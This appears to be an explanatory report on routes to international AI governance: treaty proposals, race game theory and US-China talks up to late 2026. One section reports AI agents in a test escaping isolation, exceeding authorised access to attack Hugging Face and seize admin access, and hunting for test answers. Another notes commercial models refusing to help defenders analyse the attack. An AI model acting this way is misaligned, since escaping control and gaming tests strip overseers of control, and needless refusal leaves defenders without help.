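# Treaties or existing institutions: routes to international AI governance

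## Background: the kinds of international agreement and the bodies involved

International AI governance is the effort by states, usually with companies and expert bodies taking part, to set common rules for building and using artificial intelligence. Most of the current debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some governments, researchers and campaigners want a binding treaty on these models, or at least an agreement between the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of them. Others want to extend the work of standards bodies, summits, government testing institutes and the United Nations. A third group expects little from any of these efforts as long as countries gain more from racing than from restraint.

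Superintelligence normally means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. An American announcement about SI may therefore concern ordinary systems.

### Why AI is a problem between states

Frontier developers depend on compute, the computing power needed to train or run AI. Regulators often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. EU law, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute comes from specialised chips, which can be used from another country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed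 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trained models can cross borders even more easily, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with enough hardware can download and run it.

Harm can spread in the same way. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that developers around the world use to share models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. It had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they found a way to leave messages on an internal software server, reached the internet through it, and searched outside services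 for the test's answers. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and that the goal was still a solution. The attack did not improve the agents' test scores. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had traded messages and roughly 700 had joined the attack over six days.

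Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an autonomous attacker running on an unknown model, and by then the company had gone to the police. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. It could have known sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used OpenAI's own technical report to show that the company had missed several signs of agents escaping their test environments. Hugging Face had good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, but the same delay could have been dangerous if the victim had been a foreign ministry or a power grid. The response also crossed borders. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack data because their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from hackers, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model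 from a Chinese developer whose weights anyone can download.

No AI treaty obliged the United States to warn anyone about the break-in at Hugging Face, and it is hard to say which law applied. The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI within days, and Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quoted officials who said that the company had briefed them before going public. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and the model in question was unreleased. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe and did carry duties under the Act. Both points fit OpenAI's account, in which the unreleased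 model drove the main intrusion, while agents running on Sol repeated one of the exploits and copied some private data into public view. Küsters notes that in aviation independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified ones, while for AI the public knows only what two companies chose to disclose.

Any one government could tighten the rules for its own developers, but others might not follow. Suppose two countries would both rather see everyone hold back than everyone press on. Each may still fear being the only one to hold back, since it would give up income and military strength and remain exposed to the other's models. If each also sees an advantage in pressing on alone, both press on, and both get the outcome they liked less. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

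American officials have described their position in much these terms. When Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September 2026 to set up a line for AI alerts, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two months later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. But the dilemma may be less stark than this suggests, because a developer that loses control of a model tends to suffer early. The July agents also seized administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI delayed training runs on its frontier models as a result, though no treaty required it to. Self-interest can therefore lead to some restraint, but how much more a country can safely offer depends on what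 it can get others to promise and how reliably they keep those promises.

### Four instruments, from most to least legal force

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Whether a document is a treaty doesn't depend on its title. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which sets out the general rules, covers conventions, protocols and exchanges of letters, provided the states meant to take on legal obligations. The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in 2024, sounds like a treaty but is a General Assembly resolution and creates no legal obligations.

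Governments negotiate a treaty's text and then sign it, but signing rarely binds them to all of it. To be fully bound, a state that has signed must ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to its obligations, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it when it enters into force, usually after a minimum number of states set by its text have ratified it. Until then, a signatory only has to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. States that don't join have no obligations under it. A treaty normally affects companies only through the national laws that governments pass to implement it.

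If a state breaks a treaty, the injured parties can demand that it stop and repair the damage. After a serious breach, they may suspend their own obligations under the treaty. An international court can rule only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, and no police force enforces its rulings. In practice, other governments enforce treaties by withdrawing benefits or imposing sanctions, which works better against some countries than others.

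Americans often use the word "treaty" more narrowly, to mean an agreement that the president makes with the consent of two thirds of the senators present, as the US Constitution requires. Presidents conclude most of the country's binding agreements by other means, either with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress or on their own authority. US lawyers call these executive agreements, but under international law they are also treaties. A binding AI agreement is therefore not ruled out even if, as is often said, no AI treaty could get through the Senate. US policy has also been shifting towards non-binding agreements, according to *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of proposals for new AI bodies. That shift may matter more than the difficulty of winning Senate consent.

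Political commitments are promises between governments, or by companies to governments, that are not legally binding. They include summit declarations, most General Assembly resolutions and the recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments can make them quickly because no parliament has to approve them. A government that breaks one faces no legal claim, but it may face protests or lose the other side's cooperation, and others will trust its next promise less. The US-China alert line is a political commitment, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

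Most of what states have done together on AI so far takes this form. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed work on AI at the UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the summits up to mid-2025. He found that companies and civil society take part widely, but states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiations and the implementation of what he calls soft law commitments (norms without legal force). His sources are mainly agreed texts and his own attendance at meetings, so they are better evidence of what governments promised than of whether anyone behaved differently. Maas and Villalobos are fairly hopeful that such commitments can change behaviour. They argue that informal norms can have real influence, and that a body which sets them can keep a subject under discussion when talks on a stronger agreement stall.

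A technical standard is a published specification or procedure that experts in a standards body have agreed on. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A company that falls short may lose a certificate, and perhaps a customer who insisted on one, but once a statute refers to the standard, the company can be fined. The ranking by legal force therefore describes only the initial status of these instruments. A standard written into the law of a large market may constrain a developer more than a treaty its government never ratified.

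The last kind is the company pledge, a developer's promise about its own conduct, such as testing each new model for dangerous abilities before release. A pledge commits only the company that makes it, and the company can usually rewrite it. A company that breaks its pledge gets bad publicity and, if it has misled customers or investors, may be sued. A pledge made to a government is also a political commitment, but that gives it no more legal force. After the July break-in, OpenAI made company pledges to isolate its test systems more strictly and to monitor more closely what its agents write as they reason.

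The EU's AI Act is the law of one bloc, so it fits none of the four categories. Americans had no vote on it, but it applies to any company that offers its models in Europe. Fines for some violations can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, as Foo reported.

### The bodies

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drew up the AI convention that opened for signature in 2024. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, whose General Assembly has passed resolutions on AI and created a scientific panel on it. The OECD adopted AI principles in 2019 and runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Software wrote the monitor's entry on the break-in, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). ISO and IEC, which published ISO/IEC 42001, are federations of national standards bodies whose committees write standards on subjects from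 screws to software. The AI summits are a series of meetings of governments and companies that began in Britain in 2023. Safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced AI models.

International AI governance is what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. A UN advisory group reported in 2024 that governments, companies and others had adopted hundreds of guides and frameworks for AI, and that no representative global framework tied them together. Natorski adds that only a few states take an active part in the most important ones. This arrangement lets one forum carry on when another is stuck, but it also leaves gaps. In July the OECD's monitor logged the break-in and the Commission received a briefing, but no international body had the power to investigate.

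The choice between a treaty and existing institutions is also less stark than it sounds. Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches:

- regulating at home and relying on the effects abroad
- applying existing international law as it stands
- adapting existing bodies to AI
- founding new bodies on old models
- inventing new kinds of body altogether

One review covers 49 proposals for new international AI institutions. It focuses on new institutions because they might suit the technology better, but it warns that such proposals often underestimate how strongly recent trends push states towards extending existing institutions.

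### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain; the United States and China both sign its declaration | Political commitment |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly adopts its first resolution devoted to AI | Political commitment |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies make safety promises at the Seoul summit | Company pledge |
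| September 2024 | Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature | Treaty |
| February 2025 | Paris summit; the United States and Britain decline to sign the statement | Political commitment |
| August 2025 | UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI | UN resolution |
| February 2026 | AI summit in New Delhi | Political commitment |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
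| August 2026 | EU gains power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models | EU law |
| September 2026 | United States and China agree on AI talks and an alert line | Political commitment |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in major military uses of AI | Political commitment |

Three years of international AI governance produced one treaty and many promises. OpenAI's agents sent their first unauthorised message on 12 May 2026 and reached Hugging Face's servers two months later. The question is which route could realistically constrain frontier AI, and how soon.

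## The case for a binding treaty on the most powerful AI

People who want a binding treaty often begin with what developers say about their own work. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called superintelligence, which his company is trying to build, probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite both men in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and describe the developers as stuck. Each may fear the result, but a company that stops alone only gives up its place to a rival. Countries face the same problem. The four researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up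 in about six months.

Voluntary promises barely change the incentive to race, because a government that breaks one keeps what it gains by racing, while those that keep their word fall behind. Supporters of a treaty conclude that restraint requires obligations on every serious competitor, with penalties that make cheating not worth the risk. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) add a practical reason to act across borders: the supply chain for AI chips is global, and no regulator can track it alone.

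### The race as a game

To put the prisoner's dilemma into numbers, suppose the United States and China each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or to race. Higher numbers are better, and the American result comes first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 points by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is one point better in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

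If a treaty adds a penalty F for racing, and inspectors catch a racer with probability p, racers face an average penalty of p × F.

- Against a rival that holds back, racing brings 4 − pF and holding back brings 3. Holding back is better if pF > 1.
- Against a rival that races, racing brings 2 − pF and holding back brings 1. Holding back is again better if pF > 1.

Below that value both sides still race, and at exactly 1 both are indifferent between racing and holding back. If inspectors are sure to catch a cheat, the penalty F only has to exceed 1. If they have an even chance, it must exceed 2. If they catch one cheat in ten, it must exceed 10, which is two and a half times everything a lone racer could win, and few governments would believe such a threat. False alarms raise the required penalty further, because if inspectors have a probability q of wrongly accusing a state that is holding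 back, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1.

### What the model leaves out

The penalty gives a state a reason to keep a treaty it has signed, but whether it signs depends on what it expects from a race. With the numbers above, both states would sign, because mutual restraint is worth 3 to each and a two-sided race is worth 2. If the United States instead expected to win a two-sided race and valued it at 3.5, mutual restraint would be a loss, and no penalty clause would persuade it to sign. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology is. So a state confident of its lead has the least reason to sign, and American officials talk as if the United States is in that position.

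The model also assumes that somebody punishes a racer even when both sides are racing, which is doubtful because a government that is racing is unlikely to penalise its rival for doing the same. If the penalty applies only to a lone racer, each side does best to hold back when the other holds back and to race when the other races. The game then has two stable outcomes, and which one the sides reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that global AI competition already looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

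Danger has a similar effect. Suppose that a single racer is enough to cause a disaster that takes 5 points from every country. A country that races alone now gets −1, while it would get 3 if both sides held back, so nobody would race against a rival that holds back. Once one side races, the disaster happens anyway, and the other does better to race (−3) than to hold back (−4). This is closer to how the most worried supporters of a treaty see the problem. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building superintelligence. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, opens with students who grasp the danger and ask why anyone is still building it. On this view, the main purpose of a treaty is to assure each government that the others have really stopped. Martin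 and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. In the original table, that is true only once pF exceeds 1. With the danger counted, it can be true without a penalty, provided each side trusts the other to hold back.

Real rivals also meet more than once. If one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, the side that cheats gains 1 point now (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). When each side values each round at more than half as much as the one before it, the later losses outweigh the gain, and cooperation can last without any outside penalty. This doesn't work if the first side to build superintelligence wins everything, because there would be no later rounds.

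Governments can also sabotage each other. In the one-round version of Root's (2026) model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, cooperation between two countries produces the most growth, yet both choose sabotage. Companies, not governments, train most frontier models, and the essay *The AI Regulator’s Dilemma* applies the same test to them: a developer must gain more from following the rules than from secretly breaking them. Fining a state does little to deter a developer unless the state passes the cost on to it.

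### The proposals, clause by clause

The first of the main proposals, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), borrowed from nuclear governance and predates the current arguments about superintelligence. Scholefield and colleagues followed in 2025 with a "conditional AI safety treaty", and Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft agreement that November. In June 2026, the online magazine Persuasion published a call for a ban, written by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI.

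| Proposal | Trigger | Obligations | Overseer | Penalties | Exit or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The largest training runs (10^26 FLOP in 2024), rising over time | National rules that lead to licensing | National regulators and an International AI Agency | No imports of advanced chips | A state that loses its certificate loses chip imports |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold that safety institutes set | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | A network of safety institutes | None specified; each state enforces | None specified |
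| Scher and colleagues | Approval from 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | Limits on training, chips and research | A US-China council and a technical body | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Limits end once the danger has passed |
| Miotti | Any development of superintelligence | National bans | None named | Export controls and sanctions on outsiders | None specified |

Under Belfield's plan, companies would first notify their government of a very large training run and later need its approval, much as rocket companies do for a launch. They would also have to protect their models from theft, accept audits of their data centres and submit to independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would check each country's rules and help to spread access to AI, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both inspects nuclear sites and promotes civilian nuclear energy.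 A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would keep advanced chips from any country without a certificate from the AI agency.

Chips are a good lever because so few companies can make them. By Belfield's count, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of controlled nuclear goods. Losing access to chips would be a large F for most countries, but a much smaller one for the two that matter most, the United States and China. American firms design the leading chips, and Washington already restricts China's access to them, so China would have little more to lose by staying out of the treaty unless the United States first offered to sell it chips.

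The conditional treaty relies on testing. For models above the threshold, safety institutes would examine the inner workings periodically during development, while accredited private auditors checked the company's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that work on the model paused. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and the United States and China would have to be members. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the most powerful countries would gain an interest in checking one another as soon as they signed.

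That may be true, but the proposal contains no penalty for a government that ignores a finding, so F depends on what other governments improvise. Who does the judging is also a problem, because Scholefield and colleagues accept that the deepest tests may need access and security clearance that a company will get only from its own country's institute. An American institute would then decide whether to halt OpenAI, and Beijing would have to trust its decision. The proposal calls for institutes to recognise one another's results, which would be difficult between rival countries.

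MIRI's draft leaves less to judgement. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse. Larger runs would be illegal. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers could train existing models further, but only with up to 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility.

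The draft would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restricts work on better training methods, on training with scattered or consumer hardware, on alternatives to machine learning and on making better AI chips (*Article VIII*). This is probably the hardest part of the draft to drop, and also the hardest to accept, since it would restrict work in universities.

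A council initially made up of the United States and China would run the agreement. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council would also have to approve surprise inspections, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues rely on both countries to keep gathering their own intelligence and to act on it, first through diplomacy and sanctions and eventually by disrupting the other's project. In practice, each superpower would still be penalized by the other, as happens today. The draft would add an agreed limit and a shared understanding of what breaching it means.

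The limits could last for decades. They might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and governments had strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They suggest reaching an agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building measures.

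Miotti's essay is much looser. It sets no threshold, and its penalties are for countries outside the agreement. It offers only a "trust but verify" regime for members that cheat, which is the central case in the race game. Miotti's earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), was more exact. It proposed a ban above a fixed amount of compute, which Scholefield and colleagues give as 10^21 FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of Belfield's figure, so supporters of a compute threshold can want very different treaties.

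In autumn 2026 international lawyers took up the subject in the journal Just Security. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argued that technology companies' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser from 2009 to 2013, so calls for such efforts no longer come only from AI safety groups. Two months later Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their approach sounds closer to Belfield's supervised development than to MIRI's ban.

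### Licence, conditional pause or ban

These proposals differ most over who has to prove what. Under a licence, a developer needs permission for each large training run. Under a conditional pause, it may continue under audit until an institute finds too much risk. A ban stops everyone at a fixed limit, however safe a particular model may be. Some plans combine these approaches. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license models before development and again before release, and to halt work on AI that improves itself. The piece came days after some twenty governments had called for human control of AI. Another treaty draft that Scholefield and colleagues review would let only a joint international laboratory go above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody above 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption for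 a joint laboratory.

The choice depends heavily on whether tests can detect danger in time. Scher and colleagues think they can't, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Scholefield and colleagues concede much of this, quoting the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Their text is also unclear about doubtful cases. In one sentence the institutes must be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and in the next, development pauses if they determine that it does. A model with inconclusive test results fails the first rule but passes the second, and most results at the frontier may be inconclusive.

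The July break-in supports the sceptics of testing, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. A treaty built on evaluations would have to treat the evaluations as hazardous. A compute threshold is easier to check than a judgement about risk, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a non-proliferation regime, a verification-based regime and an international monopoly, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

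### Would a treaty entrench today's leaders?

A country that has never built a frontier model may suspect the leaders of wanting to stop others from building them. The proposals give some grounds for that suspicion. MIRI's draft gives vetoes to the United States and China. Belfield would add a project in which the United States and its allies train frontier models together, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. A cap also leaves existing models in place. Belfield estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a latecomer could use at most a twentieth of that.

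Supporters reply that a ban would hold the leaders back as well, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its costs. Without a ban, they expect that perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence, if someone built one that obeyed its makers. Most countries already cannot afford to develop the most advanced AI, since Belfield expects the largest training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars. These countries would be giving up something they could not build anyway, and they could ask for something in return. Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a general treaty that treats sharing AI's benefits as equal in importance to reducing its risks, with later protocols adding the details.

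This answer works better for a ban than for licensing. Under licensing, the leaders keep advancing while everyone else needs a certificate from an agency they may not control. Belfield argues that compliance would cost little compared with training. That is true for companies, but it doesn't address the worry about states. Identical rules for every developer, as in the conditional treaty, would help more, as would seats on the governing council, which MIRI's draft allows but does not guarantee.

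### Would it give up AI's benefits?

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow exceptions, even above the cap, for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. But general-purpose models have produced some of the most striking recent results. In May 2026 an internal general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open for almost 80 years. If MIRI's draft had taken effect when it appeared in November 2025, OpenAI probably could not have developed that model, and an exception for specialised tools would not have covered it.

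Their main answer is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. This argument depends heavily on the 10% figure. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. A treaty also removes only part of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% without a treaty and 6% with one, because some countries cheat or the halt ends too early, the treaty reduces the risk by four percentage points. That reduction would still justify very large sacrifices when everyone alive could die. If the reduction were a tenth as large, the case would depend much more on what people gave up for the halt and how long it lasted.

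The length of a halt matters because a halt mostly postpones benefits. A cure that arrives ten years late can still help later patients, but not those who died waiting. Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they would rather prepare for a long halt and shorten it later. The conditional treaty would delay fewer benefits, since it would halt only models that failed. The difference depends on how often the institutes would halt a safe model.

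## The case for a US-China agreement first, and what the two have agreed

Most treaty proposals need both the United States and China, and MIRI's draft would put those two in charge. A more modest plan is for the two countries to agree on whatever they can now and bring in other countries later. Its supporters expect a first agreement to achieve less than a treaty would, but to come sooner.

### Why start with two countries

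The United States and China have the companies that build nearly all frontier models, and they also have most of the hardware. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group could identify, and China about 15%. An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover most large training runs. The gap between them also affects what each will ask for.

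Two governments can agree on a text more easily than 190. No third country can hold up the talks to win something unrelated. If one side breaks the agreement, the other knows that it is responsible for responding, whereas each member of a large group can wait for somebody else to punish the violator. In a repeated race, fear of losing future cooperation can lead rivals to keep their commitments, and this works most simply with only two.

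The US and China also don't need to share values to reach an agreement, as long as they face a common danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argued this around the time of the Beijing summit in May. Frontier models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Carnegie expected Chinese models to catch up soon. Criminals could use a model from either country against banks in both, which both governments could want to prevent.

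This argument is strongest for accidents and misuse by third parties, and weaker where a capability that threatens one country is useful to the other. A model that can break into a bank can also break into a foreign ministry, and each government may want its rival's hackers to lose that ability while its own keep it. So a shared danger can lead the two governments to warn each other without either giving anything up.

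### Subjects from easy to hard

How hard a subject is depends mostly on what each side would give up, and on whether the other could tell if it cheated.

Incident warnings are probably the easiest to agree on. A government that reports a runaway AI agent suffers some embarrassment and may reveal what an unreleased model can do, but it keeps the model. It also has a selfish reason to give warning, because the other side might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack.

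A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control comes next. Neither side could check it by inspecting the other's command systems, but both have little reason to break it, since no leader wants software to start a nuclear war. Agreeing on other military decisions is harder, because armed forces gain speed by leaving choices to machines, and a promise to keep humans "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to approving a campaign once.

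Exchanging testing methods can be risky, because a good test of whether a model can help someone break into a network also shows how to get the model to do it. The US and China could share general procedures, such as how long to test before release, with little risk, but the most useful details are those they would most want to keep secret.

Limits on development are the hardest to agree on, because each country would give up progress it wants and worry about the other's secret projects. In September 2026 neither government wanted them. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that the Trump administration had flatly rejected industry calls to slow down, citing the race with China. The Chinese foreign ministry had also pushed back on those calls that week and warned against "fear-mongering".

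### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions, and no second round followed. Carnegie concludes that the talks made no meaningful progress, but it still favours trying again.

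Biden and Xi got further on a narrower subject. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022, so only China's was new. The statement isn't binding and set up no body to follow it, but Beijing's summary of the meeting included the same commitment as Washington's. The two governments' published accounts have not always matched since.

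Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened the subject. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would discuss guardrails because the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced AI industry, according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). His reasoning suggests that leading in AI can make a government more willing to talk, even if it also makes the government less willing to accept limits.

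The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had made no formal announcement, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the plan in interviews. The two sides signed nothing on AI in Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. A more favourable assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was that the summit had helped to move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

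The two sides spent the summer preparing for the talks. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side and that China still had to decide which ministries would send officials. The delegations met in New York on 20 September, with Vice-Premier He Lifeng leading for China, four days before Xi's meeting with Trump at the White House. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the official report in China Daily, contains only one sentence on AI, after several on trade.

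*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The mechanism is an odd place to discuss AI. Bessent and He have the authority and regular contact that the Geneva delegations lacked, but they also have to settle tariffs and farm sales. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to begin with something easy. If so, AI could keep slipping down the agenda. The AI dialogue could also suffer if the trade talks break down, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

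Trump and Xi publicly contradicted each other about what China wanted. On the morning of the White House meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added that his guardrail was the Department of Justice, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Xi then used the visit to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's public stance with his officials' private discussions.

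### The September texts

The summit's two new arrangements are regular talks on AI and a direct line for warnings about AI incidents. Each government published its own list of results, and the wording differs. In the American list, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an AI Dialogue, a next exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents" as the seventh of its eight items.

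Of the two dates, only "by November" allows a meeting in October, though the difference may be a translator's slip. The two sides differ more clearly on what to call AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced an agreement between the two sides to call it "super intelligence". China's own list doesn't use the term. This matters little while "super intelligence" is only Trump's word for ordinary AI. It would matter a great deal in an agreement with real obligations, because there would never be anything to report through a channel for incidents involving superintelligence in the usual sense.

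Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify a call and what each side would have to tell the other. The July break-in shows why those details matter. If the channel had existed and the victim had been a Chinese company, the American government could hardly have warned Beijing until OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. How quickly one government can warn the other depends on how quickly developers report to them. Once Chinese officials had seen the attack, they could still have used the channel to ask whether it was deliberate.

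CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but that is a separate project, and Xinhua's description of it does not mention AI.

### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

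Bessent gave the fullest American account of the talks' purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". That would take the talks beyond warnings to testing, a more difficult subject, but the Chinese accounts of Shenzhen report no such exchange.

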